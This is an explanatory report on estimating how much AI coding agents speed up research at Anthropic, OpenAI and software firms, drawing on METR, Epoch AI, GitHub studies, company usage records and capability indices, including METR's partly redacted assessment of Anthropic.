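The simplest case is *σ* = 1, the Cobb-Douglas form. The share of time spent on coding then stays the same, so *g* equals *M*, and the speedup is *M*^*β*. Kwa set *β* at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. Writing eight times as much code then gives a speedup of √8, or about 2.83.

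If code is a better substitute for other work, with *σ* = 2, the two equations become *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *g*²/*U* = 8. Their solution is a *g* of 4.8 and a *U* of 2.9. Kwa's results for a wider range are close together:

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Coding speedup per hour (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
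| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The speedup barely changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time out of coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster. That frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all week, and a much smaller speedup per hour produces the same amount of code. The two effects cancel almost exactly when *M* is near *e*², or 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is close to that. If code output rose 30-fold, the same equations would give speedups from 3.5 to 8.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

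Kwa thought it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, and concluded that *σ* is at least 0.5. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code much less than low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the speedup is between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate was about 2.5. He thought the speedup was probably above 2, partly because he had counted only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

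All these results assume that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the speedup falls to 2 if coding took one third of that time. The invented researcher, who coded for 40% of her week, would get a speedup of 2.3. Kwa said that he was quite unsure of the share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

Another problem is that the eightfold figure is a mean. If half of the contributors wrote as much code as before and the other half wrote 15 times as much, the mean would still be eight. But applying the same formula to each person would give an average speedup of only 2.4.

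### Wordy code and code of little value

The calculation also counts a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2023. Kwa gave three plausible reasons why the two might not be equal.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first randomized trial, the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 would leave a real increase of 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code would then give a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubted that wordiness explained more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level. The later rise to eight times would have to come mainly from something else. But he noted that people who write code very quickly may stop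 reading it, which could make it longer still.

Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a statistical analysis as a single sanity check. His model accounts for extra code being worth less, but perhaps not for this much low-value code.

Researchers may also write code because they enjoy it. The model assumes that they divide their time to get the most research done, so it counts time spent building a tool for fun as evidence that the tool was valuable. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

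Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agreed that a speedup of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of real code has risen only about 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a speedup of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for the spring. Rush also questioned which employees the figure covers, since growth that came mostly from people who build products would be weak evidence about research.

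So Anthropic's count is reasonable evidence of a substantial speedup, but not enough to tell whether it is more or less than 2x. Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already has. For instance, it could have a model remove as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does, then compare how much each sample shrinks.

### Estimating the hours behind the code

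In principle, counting hours of human work instead of lines of code avoids the problem of wordiness. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. One model summarized each transcript, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the work by hand. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed attempts, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents.

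To measure the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gave savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The highest value, about 11.6, came from someone who ran more than two main agents at once on average. The other six people mostly ran one at a time and had values between 2.1 and 6.3.

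METR regarded these figures as a soft upper bound on the true speedup. When it compared the model's time estimates with 34 made by staff, the two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. Staff members who estimated their own savings on particular days all gave lower numbers. The transcripts also leave out work done without AI, and including it would lower a person's overall speedup.

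Even accurate estimates of hours would overstate the value of the work, since people do some tasks only because AI has made them quick. One person who assessed eight pull requests judged that he would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change alone and without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and spread it over the days when the contributor had recorded work on that change. It then looked for days when one person's output would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI.

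| Quarter | Working days of core contributors | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% in the first row amounts to two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 is a better comparison. That rise came in the same two quarters as the steepest growth in Anthropic's line count, so either is less likely to be an artifact of one company's records.

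The level is much less certain than the trend. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no human times to check them against. A developer who works on a change for three days but records it all on the last will also appear to have had a superhuman day. Epoch pointed out that engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently, so the estimate of hours saved is an upper bound here too. The 41 core contributors also build a coding product, and their pull requests contain no direct record of experiments or research decisions.

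### A company that doubled its pull requests

Outside the AI laboratories, researchers have followed individual developers from before they used AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

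The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output changed little when the company announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use.

A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. The median pull request instead grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

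To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By this estimate, adoption multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and may have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. If the comparison is sound, AI therefore multiplied pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects. Adoption raised output by only 12% in code projects started before 2022, an increase that could be due to chance, and by 44% in newer projects. This difference may help explain why AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial, where the projects were about ten years old.

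The extra code did not lead to more reversals. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. But reversals reveal only problems that somebody noticed quickly, and people were looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company made up the difference largely with AI reviewers:

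| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

AI developers also appear to be reviewing code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. In that code, human review comments per thousand lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. A count of merged code can therefore rise both because people write faster and because they check less, and the count doesn't show how much each contributes.

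### From lines of code to releases

In the largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed code through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

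They measured output at six stages. Developers write lines of code in files, then bundle related edits into a "commit", a recorded change with a short description. Commits make up pull requests, which add to a project, and the project periodically publishes a numbered version, or release, for people to use. The table shows the changes five to seven months after adoption. The last column adds up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

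| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure includes no contribution from unattended agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. Releases also lag behind new code, so a longer study might find a larger increase.

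Wordier code explains some of the drop after the first row, but it can't explain the rest. Each commit or release counts once, regardless of its length, and the number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller commits. The gains also shrink from stage to stage with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the kind of production function that Kwa used, applied once at each stage. The output of one stage combines with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, to produce the output of the next. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

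[*θ* *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

times as much, where *θ* is the weight on the earlier stage's output and *ρ* is again (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. Autocomplete produced 3.28 times as many lines. The formula turns this into 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits, and finally about 1.09 times as many releases. The measured factors were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10.

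With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by no more than 59% and releases by about 9%. Larger gains require help at the later stages. Agents provide some by also preparing commits and pull requests, and their effects at those stages are mostly larger than the formula predicts from lines of code alone. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the chain.

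Finished software also needs users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the numbers of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also increased. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not grow in any of the three stores. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

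The elasticity of 0.25 is below Kwa's minimum of 0.5 for *σ*, but the two estimates describe different things. Demirer and colleagues held human effort at each stage fixed, while Kwa let researchers move their time to wherever it was most useful. Still, if code and human judgment at Anthropic substitute for each other as poorly as the 0.25 estimate implies, researchers who divided their time well would not have produced eight times as much code. Much of the increase would then be code that adds little, as Rush suspected.

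The number of lines in a useful change also varies widely. On a logarithmic scale, pull requests grew about a third as much as lines in the GitHub data, but about 70% as much at the company that He and colleagues studied. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines followed the first ratio, its pull requests would have about doubled, and if it followed the second, they would have more than quadrupled.

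An AI laboratory may lose less of the gain than these developers did, because a script for one experiment doesn't need to be released or have users, and often doesn't need to be reviewed. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and which results to believe. Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck and its staff were producing far more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

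## Usage records from inside OpenAI and Google

A count of merged code includes work by both people and agents, and it includes changes nobody needed. An AI company can also look through its agents' sessions to see what its researchers asked for and whether they got it. OpenAI did this in two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on September 6, 2026, and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18. Google has released some similar data.

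### Agent use, code and experiments

The table combines OpenAI's own figures for August with figures for October from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
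| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day.

The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, not what the agents cost OpenAI. They rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if nothing else changes. Runtime and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) both include work that turns out to be useless. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens with the agent in June 2026 as in November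 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

Much less of this growth reached the later stages of research. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI's November charts show an eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor, while experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since it began counting in January 2025. It noted that Codex use had risen alongside them, but that its supply of chips had also grown a lot. The two accounts are compatible if the number of experiments climbed through the summer and then flattened.

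The pattern resembles the one Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where lines of code rose far more than releases. At OpenAI, the likely constraint is chips, since agents can write code for experiments quickly but can't supply the hardware to run them. A flat number of experiments doesn't rule out faster progress, because researchers may be running better or larger ones. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these measures. As agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

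Grendel1209 went further and argued that the November data count against METR's assessment of Anthropic, because two companies with models of similar quality should see similar gains. The argument has some merit, but it compares an output of research at one company with an intermediate step at the other. It also depends on the models being about equally useful to researchers, but Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work.

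### How OpenAI scored delegated tasks

Success rates are more informative than spending because they concern what the agents accomplished. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It did not explain how it selected the sessions, so outsiders can't tell how well they represent its researchers' work.

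The classifier can be wrong about both how long a task would take a person and whether the task succeeded. Nobody timed a person on these tasks, whereas the horizons in the founding paper by Kwa and colleagues rest largely on timed experts. Success is even harder to judge. A classifier that looked for a finished run and a written result could have counted GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment in Epoch AI's test as a success. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also favors work with a clear right answer, a bias that benchmarks share.

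OpenAI updated its method for the November report, which covers March to October. EconoTimes gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours, spends 20 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, she spends 159 minutes on average, a task speedup of about 1.13. At 46%, she spends 117 minutes, a speedup of 1.54. Doubling the success rate makes a marginal benefit substantial, though still far smaller than the growth in spending might suggest.

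The real benefit may be larger, since a failed attempt can leave something usable and a small correction can turn it into a success. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate on these tasks. The published rates don't distinguish between interventions by length, though some are a minute's clarification and others may take an hour of debugging.

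Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The average success rate across all tasks can therefore change just because researchers delegate a different mix of work.

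OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks to agents over time. It sorted the agents' output by stage of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

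Changes in the tasks researchers give agents could raise or lower the success rate. Suppose that half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March are easy and half are hard, and that agents complete 40% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. By October, they complete 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The overall rate would be 55% if the mix stayed the same, 43% if researchers had become more ambitious and three quarters of the tasks were hard, and 68% if they had learned which jobs suit an agent and three quarters were easy. For this reason, OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in the models' ability. It could isolate those changes by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

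At OpenAI, falling use of human technical support is a sign of change that doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic. Researchers seem to trust agents with some questions they used to bring to colleagues.

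### What the researchers thought

Researchers interviewed for the November report were less satisfied with the agents' judgment. According to The Rundown AI, they criticized the agents' sense of what research is worth doing and complained about "AI slop", a common term for plentiful, poor-quality output. They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped to generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

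OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, agents are worth about 67% more staff. The researcher speedup would be below 1.67, because adding staff is worth less than speeding up existing staff by the same proportion. It would be lower still if teams gave up their least productive members first, as they presumably would.

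The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues. Still, the answer is close to the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in value that technical workers reported to METR in the spring, and far below the eightfold rise in code.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

At OpenAI, agents failed or needed help on three-hour tasks more than half the time. Agents with horizons of a day or more would rarely fail at such tasks if METR's horizons carried over directly to the workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks predict with those derived from the companies' records. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the derived ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The Google data come from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon.

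METR hasn't measured every model the companies use, so Naam estimated METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ratio of 33 uses the scores of the models in question. He also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models available on September 1. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google.

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same workplace horizons, the matched benchmark predictions are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

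The 12 minutes can be checked against OpenAI's published success rates. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness *β*, so two success rates are enough to determine it. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives:

| Fitted value | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness (*β*) | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
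| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

Naam's figure of 12 minutes is close enough to the October result of 16 to suggest that it is a fair reading of the data. Using 16 minutes would lower OpenAI's ratio from 33 to 24.

Naam's frontier figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is less well supported. METR's 27-hour horizon from November is for 50% success, which usually corresponds to about five to seven hours at 80%, several times shorter than Naam's figure. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the measured results are much closer to the 6.6 hours used for the smaller ratio. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably due more to the extrapolation than to what happens in the workplace.

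### Why the gap is so large at 80%

Even a ratio of 24 depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, the benchmark prediction would be roughly 26 to 40 hours, against 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records, so the ratio would be 12 to 18. The ratio is larger at 80% because OpenAI's curve is flatter than METR's, so tasks must be shortened by a larger factor to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

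That also makes the 80% horizon sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed. Results on tasks of a few minutes would give a more reliable estimate of the 80% horizon than extrapolating from tasks of several hours.

Several features of workplace data flatten the curve even when the agents are no less capable. Errors in the estimated human times mix up some short and long tasks. Pooling different kinds of work may also flatten the curve. The data also include requests that can't succeed as given, for example because the agent lacks access to a file or the researcher forgot to mention a requirement. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

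Naam lists impossible tasks among readers' objections to his comparison, and their effect could be large. If 15% of requests are impossible whatever their length, the same October rates give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes on the rest, and the ratio falls to 12. If 30% are impossible, the horizon is 1 hour 18 minutes and the ratio is about 5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share of impossible requests. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no model could reach 80% success over all requests, even on the shortest tasks.

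Familiarity with the code could explain much of the remaining gap. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take one of its own researchers, while METR's times come from people new to the code, the two would differ by about that much even if both were accurate. Stricter standards would widen the gap, as they did when maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests.

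Naam also lists the objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Epoch AI's results support both to some extent, because a prediction based on the index would have been about the same for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Fable did better on Epoch's own work. Anthropic hasn't published success rates that would allow the same comparison for its own staff.

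Selection may also make the gap look too small. OpenAI's rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and the researchers presumably did many of the tasks they expected an agent to fail themselves. The agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all research work.

The gap between benchmarks and the workplace is large. METR's horizon describes what a model can do with a clear goal and everything it needs, while OpenAI's rates describe how often a busy researcher gets a finished result without stepping in again. Because of this difference, the figure of 33 doesn't measure how much METR exaggerates. OpenAI's rates are closer to what determines the time saved.

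### Is the gap growing?

Naam's more important claim is that the gap widens every month, since a constant gap would only delay the forecasts. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The fitted curves support his finding at that success rate, where the horizon grew by a factor of 1.3 in seven months. At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have grown nearly fourfold.

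The 50% horizon, by contrast, grew 2.6 times, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest estimate but close to the 131 days it had found for models released since 2023. The agents got much better at tasks they used to fail but only slightly more reliable on short ones. A minimum failure rate caused by impossible or misjudged tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness in reliability. The data cover only two dates, and the mix of tasks changed between them, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to establish whether the growth is exponential.

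Google's figure is a partial check on the level of the workplace horizon, but not on its trend. The horizons at the two companies are similar, at 12 and 9 minutes, which makes a quirk of one company's tools a less likely explanation. The two figures could still share a cause, such as a similar way of estimating human time.

### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI's records cover a large number of tasks that researchers actually wanted done, which neither benchmarks nor trials offer. But they include no comparison group of researchers working without agents over the same months, so they can't show how much sooner a project finished because of agents. A model's estimates of how long the tasks would take humans substitute for that comparison.

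OpenAI also decides what to measure and when to release the results. It changed its scoring method between its two reports, which makes their success rates hard to combine into one series, and EconoTimes notes that it gave no date for another update. Definitions also differ between companies. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An agent that needed two corrections might count as leading at Anthropic but would not count as an unassisted success at OpenAI.

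Naam praised OpenAI for publishing as much as it did and criticized Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. OpenAI has argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track how far AI has come in improving AI.

Such records can also show how a company responds when it tries to slow down. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An outsider would hardly have noticed the restriction from the company's total chip use, and would have greatly overestimated the slowdown in research from the Astra figures alone.

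## Growth in model capability at Anthropic and elsewhere

If agents speed up a company's research, its models should eventually improve faster. Usage records can't show whether this happens, because they cover only code and experiments. A trend in model capability is more direct evidence, but measuring it requires a scale that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks saturate long before that.

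### How a capability index joins benchmarks

A capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online note on Anthropic's method, the AECI builds on Epoch's index and can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks.

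Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI set out the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the same principle:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When *θ* equals *b*, the chance of success is one half. A program fits the values for all models and questions together so that the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible.

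Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty *b* = 0 and slope *a* = 1. An old model solves 50% of it, so its ability is 0. A middle model solves 88%, so its ability is 2. The middle model also solves 27% of a hard benchmark. If *a* is again 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty must be 3, and a new model that solves 73% of it has an ability of 4. The old and new models can be compared, even though they have no test in common, because the middle model took both tests.

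The result depends on the value of *a*. If *a* were 0.5 for the hard benchmark, the same scores would put that benchmark's difficulty at 4 and the new model's ability at 6. The step from the middle model to the new one would then be 4 units instead of 2. If the three models came out a year apart, a 2-unit step would mean steady progress, and a 4-unit step would mean the rate of progress had doubled. Real indices have enough data to estimate *a*, but the estimates are weakest at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are hard enough to separate the best models.

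Epoch rescales the final scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 180 isn't 20% more capable than one at 150, but score differences and growth rates can still be compared.

### Reading a speedup from two slopes

The progress speedup is the number of points models gain per year in a recent period, divided by the number in an earlier period. For example, Epoch AI found that the highest public ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year, so the progress speedup is 14/6, or about 2.3.

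Growth rates estimated from a few models are imprecise. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, a pace of about 18 points a year. The 90% confidence intervals for those two scores are consistent with anything from 12 to 26 points a year.

Scores that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on December 4, 2026 allow a rough calculation of the company's speedup. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of his post, gives AECI scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later. That is 15 points a year. At the same pace, Anthropic's best model would have reached 150 in October 2025. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) gives a score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model in November 2026. Measured from the projected 150, that is a gain of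 29.4 points in 13 months, or about 27 points a year, for a speedup of 1.8 over the earlier pace.

### METR's measurement

METR had much more evidence for its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from August 12 to October 29, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

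The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that each unreleased model is dated by the day most employees gained access to it, so that it can be placed on the same timeline as the public models.

METR compared growth in the AECI since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

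| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as they previously did in two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models, and the much wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Such assumptions can stretch the top of the scale, as the value of *a* did in the example above. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

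METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A rough check on the public ECI gives a similar result. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. That is 1.4 times the 14 points a year Epoch found earlier. The newer slope is based on only two scores, so the close match is partly luck, but some acceleration appears on an index that Anthropic didn't build.

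### METR's judgments about pace and cause

METR's main conclusion was a judgment based on more than the index. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

The share of the speedup that comes from AI is a second, less certain judgment. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

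If a company is moving at twice its old pace and 80% of the increase comes from AI, it would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying its current progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same share, an overall figure of 1.3 gives AI a factor of about 1.2, and an overall figure of 3 gives it a factor of about 2.1. Any of these factors would require a larger researcher speedup, and the difference between them matters for whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy.

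AI might produce such an effect by letting researchers test more ideas. One researcher recalled in an interview that colleagues had skipped some experiments because a single idea took a day or two to code, and said that with AI they tested many more. This would speed up progress only if some of the additional ideas worked and there were chips to test them on. The staff's informal reports of a twelvefold uplift came from Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

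AI was still mainly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether important findings depended on the missing material.

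Readers can therefore examine the case that benchmark scores accelerated much better than the case that AI caused the acceleration. Cotra, who took no part in METR's project and did not see the full report, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. Seeing those reasons might not settle the question, since METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

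Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Without the data, outsiders can't tell whether the redactions were broader than necessary.

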